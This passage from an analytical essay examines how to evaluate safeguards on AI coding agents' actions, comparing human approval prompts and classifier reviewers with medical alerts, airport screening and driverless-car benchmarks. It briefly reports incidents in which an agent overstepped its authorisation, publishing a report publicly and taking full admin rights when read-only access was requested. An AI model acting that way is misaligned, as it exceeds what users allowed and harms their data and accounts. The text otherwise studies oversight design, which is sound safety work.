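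A later study at the same hospital suggests that nurses still distinguish between alarms. HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017) reports that 38 nurses took about a minute on average to respond to the 50 critical alarms among 11,745. The typical response to all alarms took about ten minutes, and fewer than 1% of alarms needed action, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017). Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue* adds that nurses responded faster early in a shift, in their first year of work, and after an earlier alarm had needed intervention. The last result resembles the finding that short bursts of frequent targets helped people detect rare ones.

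Newer monitors haven't solved the problem. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reviews 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors. The effects were mainly negative in 30 studies, positive in 14 and mixed in four. Some hospitals switched alarms off because nurses couldn't keep up with them.

### Blocking the order instead

If doctors override an important warning, a hospital can make it harder to override. Brian Strom, an epidemiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, and his colleagues tried this with warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. According to Penn Medicine, the team introduced a "nearly hard stop", which blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs.

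The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two hospitals to either this block or the existing arrangement, in which a pharmacist intervened. They counted a response as desirable if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians gave the desirable response to 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) with the block and 20 of 148 (13.5%) without it.

The university's ethics board had first rejected the trial because the block seemed so certain to work that withholding it from half of the clinicians would be unethical. Six months after the trial began, the board stopped it. Four patients in the group with the block had gone without a drug they needed immediately, two without warfarin and two without the antibiotic. Penn Medicine says none came to harm, but International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports that the delays lasted up to three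 days. These were the equivalent of false blocks on an agent's actions, and they endangered patients even though the clinicians had a way around them.

If clinicians with the block would otherwise have responded like the comparison group, it stopped about 85 orders that would have gone ahead, or roughly 21 for each dangerous delay. Assuming such a delay does as much damage as a serious bleed, the block is worthwhile only if more than about 5% of those orders would have led to a serious bleed.

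The trial's main measure can't settle this because it counts every withdrawn order as a success, including any the patient needed. It may also count orders that clinicians later entered again. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support System* counts an identical prescription within 48 hours as an override because many physicians who appeared to accept an alert then prescribed the same thing again. A count of blocked actions therefore has the same weakness as an approval rate.

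After the trial, Penn's hospitals had a pharmacist call about each of these orders. About 300 patients a year still received both drugs, sometimes for good reason, as with some HIV patients. The pharmacist could ask the doctor about the patient, which the block couldn't do.

Ordinary alerts can be better than no alerts even when doctors override them nine times out of ten. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a 2025 review of 69 studies, found that almost all of them reported better prescribing, and most of those that measured patients' health reported a benefit. But the review also mentions a hospital where infections after heart surgery rose after it introduced an alert meant to shorten courses of preventive antibiotics. If the alert was the cause, it harmed patients by discouraging treatment they needed.

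### Software that learns which alerts to hide

Hospitals have tried to reduce the number of alerts by hand. Van der Sijs asked doctors and pharmacists whether the hospital could switch off 24 frequently overridden alerts for everyone, and concluded there were few safe opportunities to do so. A drug combination that a heart specialist manages every day may be unfamiliar to a surgeon, who may still need the alert.

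Machine learning could in principle choose which alerts to show each doctor. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) describes systems that learn how individual prescribers respond to alerts and use this to suppress some of them. The review reports that single-site studies have shown these systems to be feasible, but this is far from showing that patients are as safe as they were with every alert switched on.

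Like the Sophos system for closing security alerts, a filter of this kind uses people's past decisions as its standard. A filter that perfectly predicted the overrides at the teaching hospital would have hidden 733 of every 1,000 alerts. Patients would have been no worse off than they actually were, because the doctors overrode all 733 anyway, and the doctors would have had far less to read. But about 293 of the hidden alerts, including nearly all the overridden kidney alerts, deserved a change of prescription, which doctors who read every alert carefully would have made.

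The override rate, the usual measure of success, can fall even if people pay no more attention to alerts. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after it retired irrelevant alerts. The pharmacists could have treated every remaining alert exactly as before. For example, if they overrode 930 of 1,000 alerts and the hospital removed 500 that were always overridden, they would still override 430 of the remaining 500, which is 86%. Removing those alerts would save them time, but to show that their attention improved, the hospital would need to compare their responses to the same important alerts before and after the change.

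Filters can also learn from patient outcomes instead of from whether doctors overrode alerts. Chazard, Boudry and colleagues (2021), in *Towards The Automated, Empirical Filtering of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, used past records of patients taking vitamin K antagonists, such as warfarin. Outcomes are a better standard than overrides, but they have their own bias. If doctors prevent most of the harm from a risky combination by monitoring patients closely, past records will make that combination look safer than it is.

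### From prescriptions to shell commands

Reviewing individual overrides is probably the most useful practice agent companies could adopt from medicine. If people who can see the whole session judged a sample of approved commands, companies would learn what share of approvals were mistakes. In the Boston study, the two pharmacists agreed on 92% of overrides. Engineers might agree less often, because medicine has published guidelines to judge against and a session log seldom contains the owner's unwritten rules.

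These percentages don't apply directly to approvals of AI agents' actions. A doctor who overrides an alert is confirming an order she wrote herself, for a patient whose records she can check, whereas a user who approves a command is often seeing it for the first time, and a model wrote it. The user's mistakes are also harder to catch after approval. In the Boston study, patients received the medicine after only two thirds of the overrides, while an approved shell command normally runs at once.

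A false block usually does less harm in software than in medicine, because the agent can often find another way. But some commands are urgent, such as one that restores a failed payment system or cuts off an intruder. Anthropic's reported 0.4% false-block rate is an average over mostly routine work and may not apply to urgent commands. In Ji and colleagues' benchmark, the classifier's false blocks were concentrated on production systems and other high-impact targets, where delays often do the most damage.

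## How should a head-to-head evaluation be designed?

An evaluation should first define what it will estimate, which is how much harm would occur under each arrangement for a named group of users. A catch rate alone can't measure this, because harm also depends on how many dangerous actions the agent attempts and how much damage each one does. For a company choosing a default, the question might be: "Among developers who have never changed their permission settings, how many seriously harmful, unauthorised actions take effect per 1,000 finished tasks with permission prompts, and how many with the classifier?"

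That wording settles several disputes before there are any results. It covers only the people whom a new default would affect. It counts actions that take effect, so a reviewer gets no credit just for blocking a lot. It also specifies that the study will measure harm per finished task rather than total harm.

### What logs leave out

Agent companies already have huge numbers of recorded approvals and refusals, and they could cheaply run a classifier over the same actions. But the records show what an action did only if the user approved it. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Their main example is bail, which Kleinberg and others studied further in 2018. A court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge releases them, so nobody can check a model's predictions about the people judges kept in jail.

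In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D’Amour (2025) describes meeting the same problem while advising a company that made small loans. When a loan officer had approved a loan that the model would have refused, repayment records showed who was right, but they couldn't do so in the opposite case because the loan was never made.

Likewise, logs can show whether a classifier would have stopped the harmful actions that users approved, but not whether it would have let through harmful actions that users refused. D'Amour gives a formula for the uncertainty this leaves when the data come from a single human arrangement. The difference in the cost of errors between the people and the model can lie anywhere in a range of width

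(1 + *ℓ*) × (share of cases that people refuse and the model would approve),

where *ℓ* is the cost of a false block relative to a miss. Suppose users refuse 300 of 10,000 actions, and the classifier would have allowed 270 of those. If all 270 were dangerous, the classifier would have missed 270 dangerous actions that people caught. If none were, it would have avoided 270 false blocks. When a false block costs very little, the range is about as wide as 270 missed dangerous actions. That is useless if, as in the running example, only about 20 of the 10,000 actions are dangerous.

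Refused commands are easier to judge than refused loans, though, because the command is still in the log. An engineer can read it or run it in a copy of the project. This often shows what the command would have done, but it doesn't always show whether the user had a good reason to refuse. For example, a developer who refused to let an agent cancel a colleague's jobs may have been following a rule that appears nowhere in the session. When decision-makers see information that the records lack, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) offers only partial identification, meaning a range of possible answers.

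Lakkaraju and colleagues propose a method called contraction, which uses differences in leniency between decision-makers. It starts with the most lenient judges, because the records contain outcomes for most of their defendants. The researcher removes the defendants to whom the model assigns the highest risk until the release rate matches that of a stricter judge, then compares how many of the remaining defendants failed to appear with how many of the stricter judge's did. The method only works if lenient and strict decision-makers face similar cases, which a court can arrange by distributing defendants among judges more or less at random. Agent companies can observe outcomes for every action of users with no check, since those users let everything run, but their cases may not be similar to those of stricter users. A developer who turns off the checks may be working on an isolated machine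 with nothing valuable on it.

Random assignment removes that bias and much of the selective-labels problem. D'Amour explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues, who showed that a randomised trial of two live arrangements measures the difference in their errors even though nobody sees what the refused cases would have led to. If both groups face the same number of dangerous actions on average, and 14 fewer take effect in one group, that group must have refused 14 more of them. Researchers therefore only need to count the harm that occurs and the total refusals in each group.

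### Choosing the arms and assigning people to them

A full evaluation would have five groups, or arms.

| Arm | How it works | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| No check | Every action runs, in a disposable copy of the project | How many dangerous actions the agent attempts and how much damage they do |
| Ordinary users | People do their own work and answer prompts as usual | Protection from prompts in normal use |
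| Careful reviewers | People have time, the full session and no other task | What people can achieve under good conditions |
| Classifier alone | The classifier allows or blocks, and never asks | The effect of replacing the person |
| Classifier with escalation | The classifier sends what it would block to the user | The effect of having both |

The careful reviewers need the most preparation. They should know the project, be able to open any file that a command would run, and be paid for both correct approvals and correct refusals, so that refusing everything doesn't pay. Dangerous actions should be as rare for them as for ordinary users, so that rarity can't explain any difference between the two groups.

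Researchers should measure the escalation arm directly instead of calculating its result from the other arms, because a person who sees only the actions a classifier has flagged may pay closer attention, or may assume that the flags are false alarms.

Assigning sessions at random requires fewer participants, because each person provides data for several arms. But someone who spends the morning without approval prompts may answer them differently in the afternoon, so a study of habits should assign each person to one arm for several weeks. If colleagues share servers, the study should keep each team in a single arm. Otherwise an agent in one arm could delete files that belong to someone in another, and the harm would be counted against the wrong arm.

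Some people assigned to prompts will write broad allow-rules or turn the prompts off. The main analysis should still count them in the prompt arm, because prompts that lead people to do this protect them less. A second analysis can report the catch rate for only the prompts that people saw.

Participants should be assigned to groups at random throughout the study, because people who sign up later may differ from those who sign up first. Yan initially assigned people at random to three groups, but later added participants only to the group that set rules in advance, to bring its size closer to the others. Yan also reported the results for the original random sample alone.

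### Planting actions and their harmless look-alikes

Real incidents are the best source of dangerous actions to plant. Anthropic describes two that would work well. In one, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In the other, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, but Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the account.

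The evaluation can pair each of these cases with a harmless version in which the command is the same but the user has asked Claude to publish the report or create an administrator. Only a reviewer who compares the command with the request can tell the two versions apart. Each participant should see only one version of a pair, because seeing both would reveal what is being tested.

Anthropic knows about these two incidents because its classifier stopped them, so a test made up only of such cases would make the classifier look better than it is. A test made up only of actions that users had refused would do the same for users. Researchers should include incidents that came to light in some other way, such as through a complaint about lost files.

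The planted action should also fit the session. Experimenters can get the agent itself to propose the action, rather than changing only the text of the prompt, so that the agent's explanation matches the command. Airports have long faced this problem with *threat image projection*, in which software inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener notices it. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that regulators in many countries require the technique, and that screeners in the study found visible flaws in 24% of the images.

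Such flaws can make a test too easy. In a later experiment, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025, *Evaluating artifact effects in threat image projection for X-ray baggage screening*) found that screeners detected an inserted item more often when it lined up badly with the other contents of the bag. The flaws appeared in only about one image in six and had a small effect, so they didn't ruin the test. Researchers could check planted commands for the same problem by asking a separate group of developers to pick out the planted prompts from a set of real ones. If the developers do much better than chance on the harmless look-alikes, the planted prompts look artificial.

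Labels should depend on what the user authorised. Yan distinguishes this from personal preference, since booking a ride may be part of the task even if the user would rather the agent asked first. Approving an action that is authorised but unwelcome shouldn't count as a miss. Labellers should finish before any reviewer makes a decision, and the study should report how often the labellers disagreed.

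To deal with unstated rules, researchers could give each participant a short briefing about the project and put only some of its rules in the request that the classifier sees. Comparing results for stated and unstated rules would show how much of a person's advantage comes from knowing more and how much from judging better.

Finally, the company that makes the classifier shouldn't see the test actions beforehand. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, shared attacks with Anthropic, which strengthened its classifier against them. Apollo then tested the new version on a set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks in that set that the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. If Apollo had reused the shared attacks, the improvement might have reflected only familiarity with them.

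### Judging identical actions

A classifier can judge every action that any participant sees, including ones it had no part in deciding, which allows a paired comparison. The usual statistical test, McNemar's test, ignores the actions where the two agree and checks whether the disagreements split evenly (they split 800 to six in Anthropic's experiment).

A classifier can be paired with each group of people, but comparisons between groups of people depend on random assignment. D'Amour points out that researchers can't observe how the same person would have decided the same case under different conditions. For example, someone who has judged a command with a plain prompt can't judge it afresh with a detailed one.

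Yang and colleagues compared versions of a classifier by resubmitting the same recorded actions to each. They also reran the original condition instead of reusing its first decisions, because a checker's answers can vary between runs. Yan instead generated one model decision per action before the study and used it for every participant. This kept conditions equal, but the results for that group depend on a single run of the model.

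However, a paired test stops at the first decision, while a blocked agent usually carries on. Suppose a classifier blocks 85 of 100 dangerous actions. After 40 of those blocks, the agent tries another way, and 20 of the new attempts are also dangerous. If the classifier misses 15% of those 20, three more get through, for a total of 18 instead of the 15 that the paired test counts.

A person who refuses a command can also tell the agent which branches she meant, and that correction may prevent several later mistakes. Paired tests miss this benefit. To measure it, evaluators should run complete tasks in every arm and inspect the final state of the project, as Yang and colleagues did after their paired tests. Paired tests are still useful for comparing judgement, because in complete runs the agents in different arms soon start proposing different actions.

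### Fixing the margin first

A study that finds no significant difference between a classifier and careful reviewers may have been too small to detect one, so it doesn't show that they are equally good. A *non-inferiority* trial addresses this by setting a margin in advance, the largest loss that people would accept in return for the new method's other benefits. The new method passes only if the confidence interval excludes any loss larger than the margin. Yan set no margin for how many required actions each group completed, and so did not claim that the groups were equivalent on that measure.

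The Swedish MASAI trial is a good model because it tested whether AI could take over part of a careful review without making it worse. In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two of them read it. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned to one of the two methods.

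Radiologists can't know at the time which cancers they have missed, so the researchers followed the women for two years and counted *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. Interval cancers occurred in 1.55 of every 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided to accept a rate up to 20% higher with AI. The upper end of the interval was below 1.20, so AI-supported screening passed.

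Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports "fewer missed cancer cases", based on 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without. The trial doesn't establish this, because its confidence interval extends to 18% more missed cancers with AI support.

The trial also shows why the main outcome should be harm that gets through rather than the catch rate. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* summarises results from 2025, in which screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, and radiologists had 44% less reading work with AI. Sensitivity, the medical term for the catch rate, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Combined with the numbers of interval cancers above, those percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. If the AI group had had the same 93 interval cancers as the other group,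 its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%, so most of the rise came from finding more cancers rather than missing fewer. Similarly, if an agent attempted more dangerous actions, all of them obvious, a classifier's catch rate would rise without any reduction in the harm that gets through.

MASAI's comparator was demanding. Showing that a classifier is no worse than habitual approval would mean little, because no check at all might pass the same test. When compared with ordinary users, the classifier should have to be clearly better. A non-inferiority test makes sense when the comparison is with careful reviewers, because the protection they provide is worth preserving.

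Whether the margin is set in percentage points or as a relative increase in misses matters as much as its size. If careful reviewers catch 95% of dangerous actions, a margin of five percentage points lets the classifier catch as few as 90%, which doubles the number of misses. A margin of 20% more misses, like MASAI's, would require it to catch at least 94%. Researchers should set a separate limit for false blocks, and perhaps a floor for the most severe actions. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, recommend setting such floors before testing, so that a good average can't hide a critical failure.

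### How many people and actions?

To estimate a rate *p* to within a margin of error *e*, with 95% confidence, a study needs about

1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*e*²

separate decisions. For a catch rate of 14% and a margin of two percentage points, that is about 1,150 people who each see one planted action. To detect a difference between two rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, each arm needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]/(*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

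decisions. The 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of finding a difference that really exists. The table applies these formulas and their equivalents for paired and non-inferiority tests.

| Question | Assumption | Size needed |
|---|---|---|
| How often do ordinary users catch a dangerous action, to within two points? | 14% | 1,150 people |
| Is one classifier better than another? | 85% against 89% | 1,100 decisions per arm |
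| The same, with both judging identical actions | They disagree on 8% | 390 actions |
| Is a classifier at most five points worse than careful reviewers? | Both catch 95% | 300 decisions per arm |
| Does it miss at most 20% more? | Both catch 95% | 9,000 decisions per arm |
| Does a classifier halve serious harm in live use? | 1 against 0.5 per 1,000 sessions | 47,000 sessions per arm |

About a dozen people in each group would be enough to detect a gap as large as the one between 14% and 89%. Researchers need over a thousand mainly to measure the human rate precisely, or to compare different kinds of user. Someone might choose the looser margin for careful reviewers because the stricter one requires 30 times as many decisions. The trial in the table's last row would be close to the size of MASAI, which had about 53,000 women in each group and also studied an outcome that affected fewer than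 two in 1,000. Only a large agent company could run a trial that large. The trial would need even more sessions if each user contributed several, because one user's sessions tend to resemble each other.

These figures also depend on each decision concerning a different action, so a study should use several hundred distinct pairs instead of showing everyone the same few commands.

Planting several actions per person reduces the number of people needed, though by less than it might seem. If each person sees *m* planted actions, and the correlation between the same person's responses is *r*, the number of decisions has to grow by a factor of

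1 + (*m* − 1)*r*.

With ten actions per person, the number of people required falls from the 1,150 in the first row to about 220 if *r* is 0.1, or to about 640 if *r* is 0.5. The correlation *r* will be high if some people read every prompt and others read none.

Simulated phishing gives some idea of how much people differ. An employer sends its staff fake malicious emails and records who clicks on the link. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) describes an eight-month randomised experiment at UC San Diego Health, with ten such campaigns and over 19,500 employees. SC Media UK's *Research* reports that 56% of employees clicked at least once, more than a quarter at least twice and nearly 10% three times or more. If everyone had received all ten emails and had the same independent chance of clicking, and 56% had clicked at least once,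 about 18% would have clicked at least twice and about 4% three times or more. The mistakes were therefore concentrated among some of the staff.

Results from repeated tests, such as the 56%, can also mislead. On those assumptions, 56% corresponds to only about an 8% chance per email. Anyone reporting that "most users approved a dangerous command" would need to say how many dangerous commands each user saw.

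A bigger problem with planting many dangerous actions is that people catch them more often when they are common. If 10 of 100 prompts contain planted actions, at least 10% are dangerous. Participants who notice one may also guess the study's purpose and start reading everything. Researchers can limit these effects by basing the main result on the first planted action each person sees and using later ones only to study change over time.

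Spacing out the tests may also help. The phishing experiment tested people about once a month, and click rates didn't improve over time. UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* concludes that such training, as most large companies run it, does little to reduce the risk. According to Expert Insights' *Phishing Training Falls Short*, the training lowered phishing rates by only 1.7%. These results suggest that people can take an occasional test without becoming much more alert.

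At an airport with far more frequent tests, screeners did detect a larger share of threats over time. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed four years of results from 728 screeners. The software inserted threat images into 2.9% of bags, and each screener saw an average of 345 every six months. The screeners may have become more skilled, but they may also have come to recognise the images, some of which the airport used for years.

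Buser and colleagues also checked the inserted images against covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who detected more inserted threats did better in the covert tests, so the images were a valid way to compare people. But screeners caught only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than with the images. A catch rate for planted commands may likewise rank reviewers correctly but overstate how well they all perform.

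The airport data have no usable false-alarm rate. The system recorded only the total number of ordinary bags that screeners rejected, and many of those were rejected for liquids or laptops rather than suspected weapons. Permission prompts have the same problem, since users often refuse a safe command because they want a different approach. A study could ask people at the end of the session why they refused each action. Asking immediately would discourage refusals by making them more work than approvals.

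### Testing people during their own work

The idea of testing people on the job predates airport screening. *One year later*, by Schwaninger and Wales, quotes the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who noted in 1964 that others had often suggested inserting artificial signals for radar operators and factory inspectors to find. Hsu and colleagues now propose something similar for people who approve AI agents' actions in banks. In their *habituation testing*, the bank occasionally inserts a proposal that is materially wrong but harmless, intercepts it before it can take effect, and records whether the reviewer notices.

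Under Hsu and colleagues' scheme, a bank can't claim that people approve an agent's actions merely because the software requires a click. If the records show that reviewers accept proposals reflexively, the agent counts as working more autonomously, regardless of its settings. Besides the planted proposals, Hsu and colleagues would look at how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject the agent's proposals. They have not yet reported results from such tests.

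Measuring one person this way takes a long time. Buser and colleagues found that it took roughly 100 inserted threats per screener to tell stronger screeners from weaker ones with modest reliability. A developer who answers 50 prompts a day, one in 1,000 of them planted, would need 2,000 working days to see 100. Habituation tests that plant prompts at a realistic rate can therefore measure a department but not an individual. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores, but doing the same to developers over one or two planted prompts would be unfair and might teach them to refuse whatever looks like a test.

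Consent is difficult because fully explaining the study would change the behaviour researchers want to measure. Yan told participants that the study was about working with an AI assistant and that they could leave at any time. Yan was working independently and had no access to an ethics board, so none reviewed the study. The lack of review is easier to accept for an 11-minute simulation with no real accounts than for a test during someone's job, where refusing to take part may feel risky.

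For live work, people could agree beforehand that some prompts over the next three months may be tests, without learning which ones or what kind of mistake to look for. The warning will probably make them more careful for a while, so the first planted action should come several weeks later. When the study ends, they should learn what happened and be able to withdraw their data. Data from airport screeners are useful even though the screeners know that software tests them.

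Planted actions can do harm even if they never run. A user who sees an agent trying to delete a production database might reasonably shut down the server or wake a colleague. The software should therefore reveal the test as soon as the user refuses, as airport screening software does. If the user approves, the software should simulate the result only briefly before revealing the test, since someone who notices the mistake a minute later may start an emergency recovery. Researchers should also direct the command at a decoy, so that it destroys nothing valuable even if the software fails to block it.

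Tests can also make people less careful about real danger. Buser and colleagues warn that when baggage screeners learn the software has not inserted a threat, they may wrongly assume the bag is safe. A developer who knows that some alarming prompts are tests might approve a real one, thinking it can't take effect. Researchers should therefore keep planted actions out of sessions that can change production systems, and test reviewers of high-stakes work in a realistic copy of those systems instead.

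A live trial also needs rules for stopping early. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a planned safety analysis of the first 80,033 women in MASAI. The AI group had 6.1 detected cancers per 1,000 women and the other group had 5.1, which was enough to show that detection had not fallen. In a trial of agents, an independent group should receive the same kind of interim comparison, covering both the harm that got through and the urgent work delayed by false blocks. The group should be able to end any arm that is doing clearly worse.

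## Which comparator should govern which decision?

A trial can estimate how much harm gets through under each arrangement, but someone still has to decide which comparison to act on.

### The case for ordinary users

One view is that a company choosing a default should ask what the people who never change it would otherwise do, as Anthropic did in August.

Waiting for a better classifier also has a downside. In the running example, a habitual approver lets through 17 dangerous actions in every 10,000, the classifier three and a careful reviewer one. A company that kept the prompts until its classifier matched the careful reviewer would be holding out for an improvement of two per 10,000, and in the meantime it would let through 14 more per 10,000 than if it used the current classifier.

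Tiresome prompts also encourage people to turn the checks off, which Anthropic says was happening at Gusto before the company adopted auto mode. OpenAI therefore has reason to compare its reviewer with both manual approval and Full Access, where nobody blocks anything. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval, but that figure measures convenience. They give no catch rate for people approving by hand, so their evidence that Auto-review is safer than Full Access is much stronger than their evidence that it is safer than manual approval.

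### The case for careful review

The opposing view is that ordinary users are a very weak standard of comparison. Anthropic's testers approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands, so a classifier could do better than they did and still be bad.

Other people also bear the harm. A colleague whose branches an agent deletes never agreed to depend on someone who approves actions by habit. Negligence law generally judges people by what a reasonably careful person would have done, even where most people are careless. A user can accept a lower standard for her own files, but not on behalf of everyone who shares the server.

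Anthropic partly agrees, since it still tells people to review high-stakes production changes themselves. But this advice depends on users following it, and someone who approves prompts without reading them is unlikely to switch modes before touching a production database. Organisations can do more, because administrators can enforce one mode for everyone or turn the classifier off.

However, requiring the classifier to match a careful reviewer before changing the default would leave most users approving actions out of habit, because keeping the prompts doesn't make anyone read them.

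### Redesigned prompts as a fourth comparator

People approve commands out of habit partly because prompts are frequent and give little information about what a command will do, so the habit could change if the prompts did. The companies that now measure their classifiers against those prompts also designed them. A classifier should arguably have to outperform the best prompts a company could offer, which would be fewer and clearer.

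Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, make the fullest case for this. They reviewed 59 papers and 21 agent products. Of the products, 15 asked users to approve actions, 16 let them limit what the agent could reach, and 14 let them write policies. By their count, none used a model to check actions against the user's intent. They take this as evidence that human participation is indispensable, and conclude that when people participate badly, the solution is to improve their participation.

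The evidence from industry practice dated quickly. Claude Code and Codex are two of the products they name, and both now have model reviewers.

Their argument about missing information is stronger. Some decisions depend on information the user never wrote down, as with nearly all the out-of-scope actions that Yang and colleagues recorded. A more capable model can't supply that information.

Wang and colleagues propose several remedies. One is *risk-adaptive approval*, in which the software asks only about risky actions. Another is to let users withdraw permissions as easily as they grant them, which only two of the 21 products supported in any form. A third is to ask about ambiguities in the request before the agent starts, while the user is still thinking about the task. This last remedy seems the most promising, because agents in Yang and colleagues' experiment proposed no out-of-scope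 actions once the request contained the rules.

How well risk-adaptive approval works depends on how well the person decides. In the running example, the classifier blocks about 57 of 10,000 actions, 17 of them dangerous. Suppose it instead sends all 57 to the user with a clear prompt, and she does as well as the best group in Hossain and colleagues' experiment. She blocks 13 of the 17 dangerous actions and allows 34 of the 40 acceptable ones. Seven dangerous actions now run instead of three, and there are 34 fewer false blocks. This is worse overall if a dangerous action does more damage than about eight false blocks.

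Now suppose the classifier's blocks stand, and the user must also approve every action that can't be undone. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, as Anthropic estimated for its API, she sees at most 80 prompts, which take about 45 minutes to read. If all 20 dangerous actions are among those 80, and her misses are independent of the classifier's, fewer than one gets through on average. The classifier alone lets through three, so it does much better than habitual approval but worse than this combination.

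Those assumptions are generous. Under them, a quarter of her prompts would concern dangerous actions. The share would probably be far lower in real use, so she might soon go back to approving by habit.

The main reply to Wang and colleagues is that hardly anyone has deployed such designs. They found risk-adaptive approval in none of the 21 products, though Amazon's Kiro now has a similar design, which sends the user about 2% of the actions its model reviews. The experiments are also discouraging, since people approved about a quarter of violations even with the clearest prompts, and showing Yan's participants fewer prompts didn't make them stricter.

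Browser warnings are a weaker precedent than Wang and colleagues suggest. They write that users click through more than 90% of certificate warnings without reading them, but they cite Alahmadi and colleagues' study of security analysts. Browsers recorded lower rates, and most people still did not understand the warning after the later redesign.

The Declaration of Helsinki, which sets out ethical principles for medical research on people, offers a reasonable compromise. It says researchers should normally test a new treatment against the best *proven* one. By that standard, an untested prompt design is no reason to delay a classifier that is already better than what users have. But a company that never tests better prompts can't claim its classifier is the best protection available, only that it is better than the prompts it used to ship.

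### How driving handled the same choice

Regulators and manufacturers of self-driving cars have had to choose whether to judge the cars against an average driver or a careful one. UN Regulation 157, which the United Nations says has been in force since January 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. The text from the UN's Economic Commission for Europe lists situations in which the car must avoid a collision, such as when a slower vehicle cuts in with enough warning. In other conditions, the system must minimise risk at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver" could. Authorities use this standard to decide whether to approve a type of vehicle before it goes on sale.

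The regulation also requires the car to check that the driver is paying attention, a test that permission prompts lack. The car must treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two signs, such as blinking or deliberate head movement, have confirmed within the last 30 seconds that they are available. Without that confirmation, it must warn the driver and, within 15 seconds, ask them to take over.

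"Careful" is hard to define. The regulation offers two mathematical models of a careful driver as guidance. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, applied them to 38 real near-crashes in which another car had cut in. The first model braked in 34 of them, later than the real driver in 27, and crashed in three. The second braked earlier than the real driver in 28 and never crashed, but it once reacted to a car two lanes away.

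None of the real drivers crashed, partly because the researchers had selected near-crashes. Two thirds of the drivers were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues think the group was probably closer to average than to careful. A benchmark labelled "careful" can therefore be more lenient than ordinary driving, and another can set a standard that no person could meet. Nobody has validated the 95% assumed for careful reviewers of agents' actions.

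Regulators have since left more of the definition to manufacturers. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) notes that a company could base the comparison on accident statistics, traffic violations or changes in traffic flow. Draft rules for fully driverless systems keep the competent driver as the standard (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). But under proposed guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers would explain how they apply the concept, and no method would be presumed better than another. According to the United Nations (2026), the draft regulation will count as adopted six months after 30 July 2026 unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object.

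The driverless taxi company Waymo uses different comparators for different decisions. Before it removed the person from the driver's seat in Phoenix and San Francisco, it compared its software's performance in simulated emergencies with that of a modelled driver who is never impaired and always watches the hazard. Waymo (2022) says no such driver exists and that it also uses the model to evaluate new software releases. In June 2026 it presented a successor, a "careful, competent human driver benchmark" (Waymo, 2026).

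Waymo compares its cars' results on the road with those of ordinary drivers. Waymo's *Safety Impact* covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about three instead of 58. Crashes causing any injury were down 82%. Waymo calls this comparison retrospective validation and uses other methods to judge whether its cars are ready.

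This order is practical because the careful-driver model is available earlier. The benchmark rate for human drivers is about one serious-injury crash every five million miles, so a company can't compare its cars with that rate until they have driven a very long way. The careful-driver model also prevents a company from releasing a car that is only better than an average that includes drunk and exhausted drivers.

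The population figures also show how much a percentage improvement depends on the baseline. Waymo's injury-crash rate is similar in San Francisco and Phoenix, at 0.67 and 0.56 per million miles. But its reported improvement is 90% in San Francisco and 71% in Phoenix, because the human benchmark is more than three times as high in San Francisco. Likewise, a classifier that catches the same actions at two companies could look better at the one with more careless reviewers.

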